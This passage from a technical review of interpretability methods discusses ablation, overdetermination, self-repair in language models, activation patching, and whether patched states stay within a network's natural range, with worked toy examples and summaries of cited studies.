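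The same choice arises when a researcher changes one coordinate of a vector. The point (3, 4) is 5 units from the origin, and a researcher could change its first coordinate to 4 in at least three ways. Keeping the second coordinate fixed gives (4, 4), keeping the direction from the origin fixed gives about (4, 5.33), and keeping the distance from the origin fixed gives (4, 3). If a network first rescaled its input to a standard length, the change that keeps the direction fixed would have no effect downstream, while the other two could.

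*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) proposes a different framework, in which each constraint applies only under specified interventions. According to Beckers and colleagues, it was designed for systems in equilibrium and has no operation for disconnecting variables. *Factored space models* notes that neither framework has a rule like d-separation for predicting independences. This is a minor drawback for experiments on a network, since the researcher can observe the results of interventions directly.

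### Features spread across neurons

Interpretability researchers often describe a layer in terms of features, each of which depends on many neurons. Hard interventions on neurons are poorly suited to changing one such feature alone, because one neuron can contribute to several features. For example, suppose two neurons have values h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, and two features are defined as F = h1 + h2 and G = h1 − h2. Then F = 4 and G = 2. Setting h1 to −1 would bring F to 0 but also change G to −2.

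Geiger and colleagues deal with this by allowing an intervention to use the old value to compute the new one. They call this an interventional. To set F to 0 and preserve G, the researcher first computes G from the network's ordinary activations, then sets h1 to G/2 and h2 to −G/2. The neurons are then 1 and −1, so F is 0 and G is still 2.

Some sets of these operations behave like ordinary interventions on separate variables. Changes to different features give the same result in either order, and a second change to the same feature replaces the first. Geiger and colleagues call such a set an intervention algebra. The operations on F and G form one because F and G are a new pair of coordinates for the same two neurons. A researcher who uses this remedy has to specify a complete set of coordinates, since "set F to 0" is ambiguous without saying what else stays fixed. Methods for learning useful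 feature directions are part of causal abstraction.

The remedy does not work for every set of features. If a researcher adds a third feature, H = h1, to the two above, then H always equals (F + G)/2, so the three can't vary independently. The same problem arises whenever a researcher describes a layer with more linear features than it has neurons. Changing one feature then changes at least one other, so a researcher experimenting on a single feature has to specify which others change.

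## Redundancy and compensation: causes that show no effect when removed

Researchers often test whether a unit matters by removing it and checking whether the output changes. They call this ablation. In practice, they overwrite the unit's value with zero, with its average over many prompts, or with its value on an unrelated prompt. In the two-copy network, ablation gives a misleading answer. With X = 1, the results are:

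| Intervention | A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(A = 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| do(B = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do(A = 0, B = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who tested one unit at a time on this input would conclude that neither matters.

### Overdetermination and actual causes

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the use of interventions in interpretability to the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. In this theory, an event E depends causally on C if E would have occurred with C but not without it. By that standard, Y = 1 depends on neither A = 1 nor B = 1. The output is overdetermined, because each copy is enough to produce it.

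Lewis thought dependence was sufficient for causation but not necessary, because C also causes E if a chain of dependences leads from C to E. This doesn't help with the two-copy network, because A affects Y directly, with no variable between them to form a chain.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares three versions of a definition that handles such cases. All three keep Lewis's test but allow the researcher to fix some other variables first. In the original version, those variables can be fixed at values they did not actually have. If we first set B to 0, Y remains 1 while A is 1, as the definition requires, and Y now depends on A. A = 1 is therefore a cause of Y = 1, and by the same reasoning so is B = 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) similarly counts both lightning and an arsonist as causes of a forest fire.

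The modified version allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. Since B is actually 1, A = 1 is no longer a cause by itself. The pair "A = 1 and B = 1" is a cause, because setting both to 0 changes Y and setting only one to 0 does not. Halpern calls each member of such a pair part of a cause, and says he knows of no convincing way to show that any one definition is right. The choice of definition makes little practical difference to someone studying a network, since both versions require an experiment that changes B as well as A.

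The modified version was designed for a different kind of case, called preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and breaks it. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so Lewis's simple test fails again. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays intact, so her throw is a cause. The equivalent experiment in a network is to ablate one unit while holding its possible substitutes at their values from the normal run.

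### Missed causes

Mueller first argues that ablating one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes. Because neural networks have continuous values, each cause may have a small effect instead of none. Suppose two neurons each add 6 to the input of a logistic unit that starts at −2. The unit's output is 0.99995 with both neurons, 0.982 with one and 0.119 with neither. Removing one neuron lowers the output by about 0.018, while removing both lowers it by 0.881. Researchers who look for circuits usually discard components whose effect falls below some threshold, so they could easily discard both neurons.

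Mueller recommends injecting high activations into inactive units as well as ablating active ones. In the two-copy network, injection reveals the arrow from A to Y that ablation misses. If the output were "A and B" instead, injecting a high activation into A would not change the output at X = 0, but ablating A would change it at X = 1.

It is unclear how often simultaneous overdetermination occurs in large language models. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated it there, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each remains detectable. Preemption was already well documented.

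### Why dependence is not transitive

The second argument concerns chains of causes. B can depend on A, and C on B, without C depending on A. In a standard example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

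Lewis insisted that causation itself is transitive, partly to deal with preemption. Halpern and Pearl note this in *Causes and Explanations*, where their own definition makes causation non-transitive. Halpern later gave sufficient conditions for transitivity in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to Be Transitive* (2022). As Mueller restates them, they concern two values of each variable, with c1 different from c2. For the hiker, c1 is survival and c2 is death:

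| Condition | In the example | Holds? |
|---|---|---|
| A = a1 leads to B = b1 | With a boulder, the hiker ducks | yes |
| B = b1 leads to C = c1 | A hiker who ducks survives | yes |
| A = a2 leads to B = b2 | With no boulder, the hiker doesn't duck | yes |
| A = a2 and B = b2 lead to C = c2 | With no boulder and no ducking, the hiker dies | no |

Cancelling paths in a network have the same structure. If a later layer subtracts from a token's logit exactly what an earlier layer adds, changing the earlier layer's contribution leaves the logit unchanged, even though the later layer depends on the earlier one and the logit depends on the later one. McGrath and colleagues call this pattern erasure.

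Dependence is also transitive if A can bring about every value of B and every path from A to C goes through B. Mueller suggests that dependence would be transitive through the whole residual stream because it is a bottleneck for information, but a bottleneck alone is not enough. Suppose the stream contains two numbers, A and D, and the output equals D. The stream depends on A and the output depends on the stream, but the output does not depend on A. Similarly, a single unit can change the stream only in certain directions, and those changes may have no effect on later layers.

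Mueller illustrates the practical problem with Pythia-70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had looked for the features that lead it to continue a numbered list with "4". They found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in their circuit explained how that feature arose. Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on the feature's activation instead of on the output. This revealed a chain in which layer 0 detects particular numbers, layer 1 detects series of numbers in any order, and layer 2 detects increasing series. The search also found features for numbered citations, which may just reflect the texts in the dataset.

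The case shows that the choice of target can hide much of a mechanism. The early features may still have affected the output, but too weakly for the original search to keep them. Mueller advises treating each arrow in a circuit as a claim about two neighbouring components, and testing separately whether the first component affects the final output.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-known case of preemption in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. The researchers measured performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. When they removed all three name movers, this difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the name.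 They labelled the eight most influential of these other heads "backup name movers", four of which already behaved much like name movers before the removal.

This discovery led the researchers to propose a test called completeness. A circuit should match the whole network both on normal runs and when the same components are removed from each. In the two-copy network, a circuit that contains only A reproduces every ordinary output. But if we remove A from both and set X = 1, the circuit outputs 0 while the network still outputs 1. The GPT-2 circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. A targeted search, however, found sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 87% of the original logit difference.

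The researchers suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports an experiment that ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. Ablating an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's preferred token, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

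Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work to individual heads and ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the difference between a head's own contribution and what the model loses without it. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely across tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

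The rescaling step after the last layer produces part of the compensation, without any change in later heads or neurons. It divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so everything left in it is scaled up. Suppose one head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10. If ablating it makes the scale factor 2% larger, the new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a drop of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution, though they treat this figure as a rough guide. They also found small groups of neurons that normally counteract a head and do so less when it is removed, but the groups differed between prompts. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

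Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured these parts separately in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* by removing ten heads that retrieve the correct name in GPT-2 XL. The rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression by heads that normally lower the answer's logit, 0.51 was the net response of all other heads and feed-forward layers, and the remainder came from rescaling.

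They also found less repair in larger models. After damage of 0.5 logits, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters recovered slightly more than it had lost, while one with 12 billion parameters was still down about 0.38 logits. A null result in a small model may therefore not carry over to a large one.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that the rock-throwing case suggests. They removed GPT-2's three name movers and held the backup heads at their normal outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups do carry part of the repair. By the modified definition, the name movers also count as causes of the original answer to the extent that removing them matters when the backups can't respond.

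### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that many components described as "backup" or "self-repair" respond to the ablated part all the time, and that removing it only makes this visible. The terms themselves suggest that a component takes over only when something breaks.

One study used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge whether a statement is true or false. Each statement is paired with another that differs only in the fact it asserts and has the opposite truth value. The outcome is the margin by which the model scores the correct verdict above the incorrect one. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, account for 53–57% of the total effect on this margin.

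The first step is to put every possible ablation of the core on a common scale. Let a be the core's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on the partner prompt, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with a value v is then equivalent to a dose

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

The dose is +1 if the core keeps its original value a, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 at the partner's value a′. If a = 6 and a′ = 2, setting the core to zero gives a dose of −2, well past the partner's value. If a = 4.5 and a′ = 3.5, it gives a dose of −8. An experimenter who sets a neuron to zero on many prompts therefore applies very different doses without choosing them.

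The second step measures how much a downstream unit contributes at each dose. The procedure is a nested intervention, with one change made inside another:

1. Run the original prompt with the core at dose λ and record the margin.
2. Run the partner prompt with the core at the mirror-image value on the other side of the midpoint, and record the unit's activation.
3. Repeat the first run with the unit overwritten by the activation from step 2, and record the margin again.

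The unit's contribution, E, is the first margin minus the second. It is positive if the unit's own value supports the correct verdict better than the partner's value would. Ahmad and colleagues propose that it follows an affine law, meaning a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not vary with the dose, and γ is how strongly the unit is coupled to the core. A unit with negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with positive γ is called a relay. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line for true statements gives a contribution of −1.06 at dose +1, −0.33 at dose 0 and +0.40 at dose −1. An ordinary ablation study might describe this neuron as a backup that had switched on.

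Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 downstream directions, which are neurons or similar components that each write a fixed vector to the residual stream. The slope reliably differed from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The lines predicted 65% to 91% of the variance (R²) at the new doses, depending on the model.

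They also tested GPT-2 small on the name-copying task, with two of the name movers as the core. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and five were backup name movers. The head with by far the steepest slope was one that other researchers had already identified as suppressing whichever token the model was about to predict.

### How far the dose law goes

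The tests at +½ and −½ fall between doses that Ahmad and colleagues had measured, so they show that the response is smooth but not that it is exactly straight. Joining the neighbouring measurements predicted the new ones better than the fitted lines did. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the law no longer holds. The main experiments cover one task and one position in the text, and the researchers selected directions whose weights were clearly connected to words for truth or falsity. The ratio of 52 to 16 may be very different for other tasks, positions or directions.

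The mirrored design also makes straight lines easier to get. Suppose that a unit stays at 0 while the core is on its original side of the midpoint, and rises in proportion once the core crosses it. Assume that the unit reacts to the core in the same way on both prompts:

| Dose | Unit on original prompt | Unit on partner prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| +½ | 0 | ½ | −½ |
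| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −½ | ½ | 0 | +½ |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

If the margin is proportional to the unit's activation, the unit's contribution is a straight line, even though the unit switched on after the intervention on the original prompt. The law therefore can't rule out every kind of dormant backup. The design seems to matter in GPT-2 as well. The count of seven heads comes from measurements with a clean reference value, and all ten heads passed with the design from the true-or-false task.

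A unit with a negative slope can still support the answer in the normal run. A head with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.1 contributes 0.4 at dose +1 and 0.6 at dose −1, so it helps at both doses.

The strongest evidence for a standing response comes from the weights, where the connection exists before any ablation. The better a unit's input weights lined up with what the core writes, the larger its measured coupling tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The claim that this connection explains self-repair in general is weaker, given that rescaling accounts for a substantial share in Rushing and Nanda's data but at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. Several mechanisms probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the model and task.

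### Changed values and changed functions

Self-repair changes the values of later components but not their functions, so it does not violate modularity. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. An internal variable x normally equals the input u, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u)

where f(x, u) is 0 if x = u, and u otherwise. With u = 3, a normal run has x = 3, f = 0 and y = 3. Setting x to 0 makes f = 3, so y is still 3. The value of f has changed from 0 to 3, but the function is the same one as before.

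Removing a head does not change the functions that backup heads, counterweights and the final rescaling step compute. Those functions could change if researchers then trained the network further, because training changes the weights.

A simplified description of the network can still fail to be modular. If a researcher describes the backup heads as components that output nothing on this task, removing the name movers will appear to change the rule for the backups. The description is wrong because it omits the causal arrow from the name movers to the backups. Ordinary runs may provide no reason to include that arrow, since the name movers are always present.

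Modularity also doesn't imply that effects are additive. Gong and colleagues report that removing the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The excess is an interaction, which complicates mediation analysis.

### What a null result supports

If ablating a single unit makes no detectable difference, we can conclude only that the ablation has no detectable total effect on the tested prompts, given the chosen replacement value and output measure, when the rest of the network responds normally. That may be all an engineer needs to know to delete just that unit and use the model on similar prompts. But the unit may still contribute to the computation, and may even have a direct causal link to the output.

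Other measurements in the intact network may not help distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. Gong and colleagues prove that the two can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. The two-copy network is a simple example if every input is X = 1, Y = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B), and an added unit C = X has no arrow to Y. A and C both have an activation of 1, and changing either one slightly or setting it to 0 doesn't affect Y. But once B is 0, ablating A changes Y and ablating C still doesn't.

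Testing every combination of units would reveal causes that show no effect when removed alone, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from a set of heads already known to matter. They measure the effect of every other head with that set present and again with it removed, then rank the heads by how much their effect grows. Given one of GPT-2's known backup heads and one other candidate, both picked at random, this method ranks the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model.

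The results on other mechanisms were weaker. The scores agreed with independent measurements of repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a known starting point. Preemption usually provides one because the active component is easier to find. With simultaneous overdetermination, each cause can mask the other's effect, so a researcher may have no starting point.

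Averages can also hide effects that change sign between prompts. Rushing and Nanda's results varied a lot between tokens, so a researcher should look at individual prompts before reporting that a head does nothing.

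## Activation patching and states the network never reaches

Activation patching, including ablation, can put a network into states it never reaches by itself. The network's behaviour in those states can be a poor guide to how it normally works.

### Cache, overwrite, rerun, score

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure. To find out where a model recalls the location of a landmark, a researcher could follow these steps:

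1. Choose a base input and a source input that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the source input and save (cache) its activations.
3. Run the model on the base input, but overwrite one activation with the saved value and let the later layers respond.
4. Score how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for the other activations of interest, such as the output of every feed-forward layer.

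The choice of source input limits what the experiment can find. An Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would reveal components that track the language of the prompt, while the Louvre sentence reveals components that track the landmark. Neither would reveal a component that only indicates that the sentence is about a location, because its value is the same for all three sentences.

One of the two inputs is usually "clean", meaning that the model gives the answer of interest on it, and the other is "corrupted". Denoising patches a clean value into the corrupted run and tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising patches a corrupted value into the clean run and tests whether the clean value was necessary. The two tests can give different results for the same component, for reasons studied in mediation analysis.

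Researchers often score a patch by the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers, which they put on a common scale:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run, the recovery is 4.5/6 = 0.75. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores whole circuits with a formula of the same form, taking the model with every component ablated as the zero point.

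*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats a score near 1 as a sign that the patched component is a sufficient causal mediator, which holds at best for the chosen prompts and output measure. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the logit difference can also give false positives, because the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer. In the example above, a patch that damaged the model enough to make the two logits equal would raise the difference from −2 to 0, for a recovery of 0.33. Checking the two logits separately would expose this.

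They still prefer logit differences to probabilities because components add to the logits. Adding 2 to a logit, by contrast, can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

The replacement value can also be set without choosing a source input. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the usual alternatives zero, mean and resample ablation. Resample ablation uses the component's value on a randomly drawn prompt. Counterfactual ablation uses its value on a prompt matched to the base input.

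Each choice corresponds to a different causal question. The table shows the result of each when applied to unit A in the two-copy network, using the ReLU version of the output, Y = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B). Without a patch, Y equals X.

| Replacement for A | Y when X = 0 | Y when X = 1 | What would happen if A… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | were always off? |
| Mean, 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | were always at its average? |
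| Resampled | 0 or 1, equally often | 1 | were unrelated to the input? |
| Value on the opposite input | 1 | 1 | had responded to the opposite input? |

The average change in the output is 0 for zero ablation, 1/4 for mean ablation and for resampling, and 1/2 for the opposite input. Four researchers, each using a different one of these methods, could therefore report three effect sizes for the same unit and each correctly answer the question they asked.

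Mean ablation sets A to 1/2, a value it never takes in an ordinary run, and the patched network then outputs 1/2, which it never does unpatched. Zero is an ordinary value of A in this network, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that an activation of zero has no special meaning in general.

### Positivity again

Mueller and colleagues cite the argument that patching with values from other inputs has the advantage of giving the component only values it would really take. This is true of the component by itself, but its value may still form a new combination with the rest of the network's state. When X = 1, for example, patching in A from a run on X = 0 creates the pair A = 0, B = 1, one of the missing cases that made the adjustment formula undefined.

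The patched run gives Y = 1, but this result is hard to interpret. "A and B" fits the ordinary runs as well as "A or B" does, so training on those inputs could not favour either function. The patch shows which function the network has, but which one it has may be an accident of training that plays no part in how the network does its task.

Some patches produce only states that the network can reach on its own. If the input were two independent bits, with A copying one and B copying the other, patching A would give a pair of values that another input also produces. Patching A and B together always gives a reachable pair, but the output is then just the source run's output, which doesn't reveal either unit's separate effect. Unreachable states arise when a researcher separates quantities that normally vary together, which is often the purpose of the experiment.

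The set of internal states that a network reaches on ordinary inputs is its natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching individual neurons can leave this range even when it has no gaps. Suppose that the ordinary states of two neurons fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Take two states on its edge:

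- The source state is c + (r, 0).
- The base state is c + (0, r).

Patching the first neuron takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base. The result is c + (r, r), and its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41% farther out than the edge.

Most patches between less extreme states stay inside the disc. If the states are spread evenly over the disc and the researcher picks two at random, roughly one patch in ten ends up outside. Grant and colleagues extend the proof to every shape except a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes, where each neuron's range does not depend on the values of the others. In the two-copy network, A and B naturally take only the values (0, 0) and (1, 1), which are two corners of a square, and a patch can produce the other two.

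They also measured the states that three popular methods produce in language models. For each method, the patched states differed more from ordinary states than two samples of ordinary states differed from each other. Some published experiments make much larger changes, multiplying a feature's value by up to 15.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Moving activations outside their natural range does not always matter. If the next layer uses only the sum of two neurons' activations, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second changes nothing downstream. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless, and they call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output after the patch.

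They give an example with four input numbers and three units:

- Unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network assigns an input to class A if the units add up to more than zero. Each class has two ordinary states. A common method, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a state from class B to move it into class A.

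| State | h1 to h4 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, but the first does so only through unit 3, which is inactive in every ordinary run. A researcher who looked only at the answers would have no reason to suspect this.

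Grant and colleagues check the diagnosis by moving the patched state to the nearest mixture of ordinary class-A states, which removes the effect. This check seems too strict. For both patched states, the nearest mixture is the average class-A state, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are 0 there, so the network does not assign it to class A. The second patch would therefore also fail the check, even though it works through unit 1, as an ordinary class-A input does. An average of natural states can be unnatural, which is another reason to be careful with mean ablation.

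A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the context adds a number to a later part of the network, and a large enough number makes the answer C. The number must exceed 1.25 in the ordinary states, but only 0.75 after the first patch. An experiment in which the context added nothing would miss this change.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. An engineer who only wants to show that a patch can control the output may not mind how it does so, but a hidden pathway is a serious problem for someone who claims to have found the mechanism the network normally uses.

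### A dormant pathway in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a specific case of this problem. They studied patches along a single direction in a layer's activations instead of patches to whole components. If v is a vector of length 1, the patch changes the base state h to

h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

so the patched state matches the source along v and the base in every other direction.

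Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and outputs 2h2 + h3, which equals x. The first hidden value is disconnected, because it never affects the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0. The third carries the signal. Now take x = 1 as the base input and x = 5 as the source:

| Patch | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
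|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Along h3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Along the diagonal of h1 and h2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Patching along the diagonal direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives exactly the right output, although neither h1 nor h2 carries the signal in an ordinary run. The two inputs differ along this direction because their h1 values differ, and the patch converts that difference into a change in h2. Patching h1 alone would have no effect, and neither would patching h2 alone, since h2 is 0 in both runs.

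Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name-copying task. They tried to find a direction that represents which of the two names comes first, using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patches along it produce the outputs that a hypothesis predicts. They searched the neurons of layer 8's feed-forward layer, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and separately searched the residual stream just after that layer.

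The feed-forward layer multiplies the activations of 3,072 neurons by a matrix that produces only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the layer's output. The researchers could therefore split each direction into a disconnected part and a remainder, and patch along the remainder alone.

| Patch | Fall in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
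|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Feed-forward layer, all neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" refers only to the three name-mover heads, since later components between them can use every direction.

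In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Patching every neuron in the layer slightly strengthened the original answer. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, where a patch replaces everything that earlier layers have written at that position. They also recommend checking what the direction does inside the model as well as its effect on the output.

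They also found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. This control is probably their best evidence. If a random layer also contains a direction that works, finding one in a trained layer doesn't show that training put it there.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the diagonal direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They see such directions as an ordinary part of how networks represent information.

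Their main technical objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. In the toy network, a state is disconnected when 2h2 + h3 = 0. Removing the disconnected part of the h3 direction, (0, 0, 1), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder changes the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the test would classify even h3 as an illusion.

This result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Under the patching formula, if the remainder is rescaled to length 1, the patch copies over the only direction that the output depends on, so the output is 5 and h3 passes. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' statement that rescaling would make the gap larger. The diagonal direction has the same remainder after rescaling, so it passes too. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this toy network under either convention. It is more informative in GPT-2,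 where the layer's output has 768 dimensions and different directions can leave different remainders.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. In rotated coordinates, the diagonal direction carries the input to the output and the other two cancel, much as x − x + x equals x. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this about the toy network, but reply that redescribing GPT-2 in a similar way would require mixing the activations of separate components, such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream. They add that it would be surprising if signals cancelled exactly in every such layer.

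Wu and colleagues' remaining objections concern the experiments. They consider a direction that flips 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, and report accuracies of around 85% in their own work on another task. They also note that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can mean very little. For example, if a model's probability for the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. However, GPT-2's average logit difference in this experiment was about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is typically about 1.6 logits, and a few components with effects of that size could together flip the answer.

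Makelov and colleagues also reported illusions in factual recall, where they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may just be overfitted to that pair.

The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order experiment, they got about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward layer, and concluded that the feed-forward layer carries hardly any information about the order. The groups disagree mostly about what a successful patch shows. The diagonal patch in the toy network shows that h1 and h2 can be used to control the output, but not that the network uses them in ordinary runs, where h2 is always 0.

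Both patches take the toy network out of its natural range, in which h1 always equals h3 and h2 is always 0. The patch along h3 gives (1, 0, 5), which is √8, or about 2.8, from the nearest natural state. The diagonal patch gives (3, 2, 1), which is √6, or about 2.4, from the nearest natural state. The diagonal patch, which works through the dormant unit, is therefore closer to the natural range than the h3 patch, which works through the normal mechanism.

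### Planting hidden pathways

Researchers usually don't know which successful patches in a real network used a hidden pathway, so they can't tell whether a method for detecting such patches works. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways themselves. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations on GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to about 7 billion parameters.

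In one task, the models chose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other, between "he" and "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". An intervention succeeded if it changed the model's answer to the source prompt's answer.

Each planted unit computes ReLU(u · x − b), where x is the input to a feed-forward layer after the patched site and u is a fixed direction. The threshold b is slightly higher than the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. If the largest value is 3.0 and b is 3.2, the unit is 0 on every benchmark prompt, but a patch that pushes u · x to 4.2 makes it 1. Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time, in four versions:

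| Version | What the planted units affect |
|---|---|
| Silent | The output, through new units |
| Hijack | One existing neuron |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range |

The pathways are inactive on the benchmark prompts, so they don't change the model's ordinary answers. The researchers could rerun any intervention with the pathways switched off. If an intervention that had produced the right answer then failed, it had relied on these pathways rather than on the mechanism the model normally uses.

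### Distance at the patched site

An obvious way to find such cases is to measure how far the patched state is from ordinary states. Liu and Chen evaluated several such measures by AUROC, which here is the probability that a measure is higher for a random wrong-mechanism success than for a random genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the range of average AUROCs across models and tasks.

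| Measure | Silent, hijack and distributed | In-range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest ordinary state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Algorithm from Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons to their ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Same, after projecting onto nearby ordinary states | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

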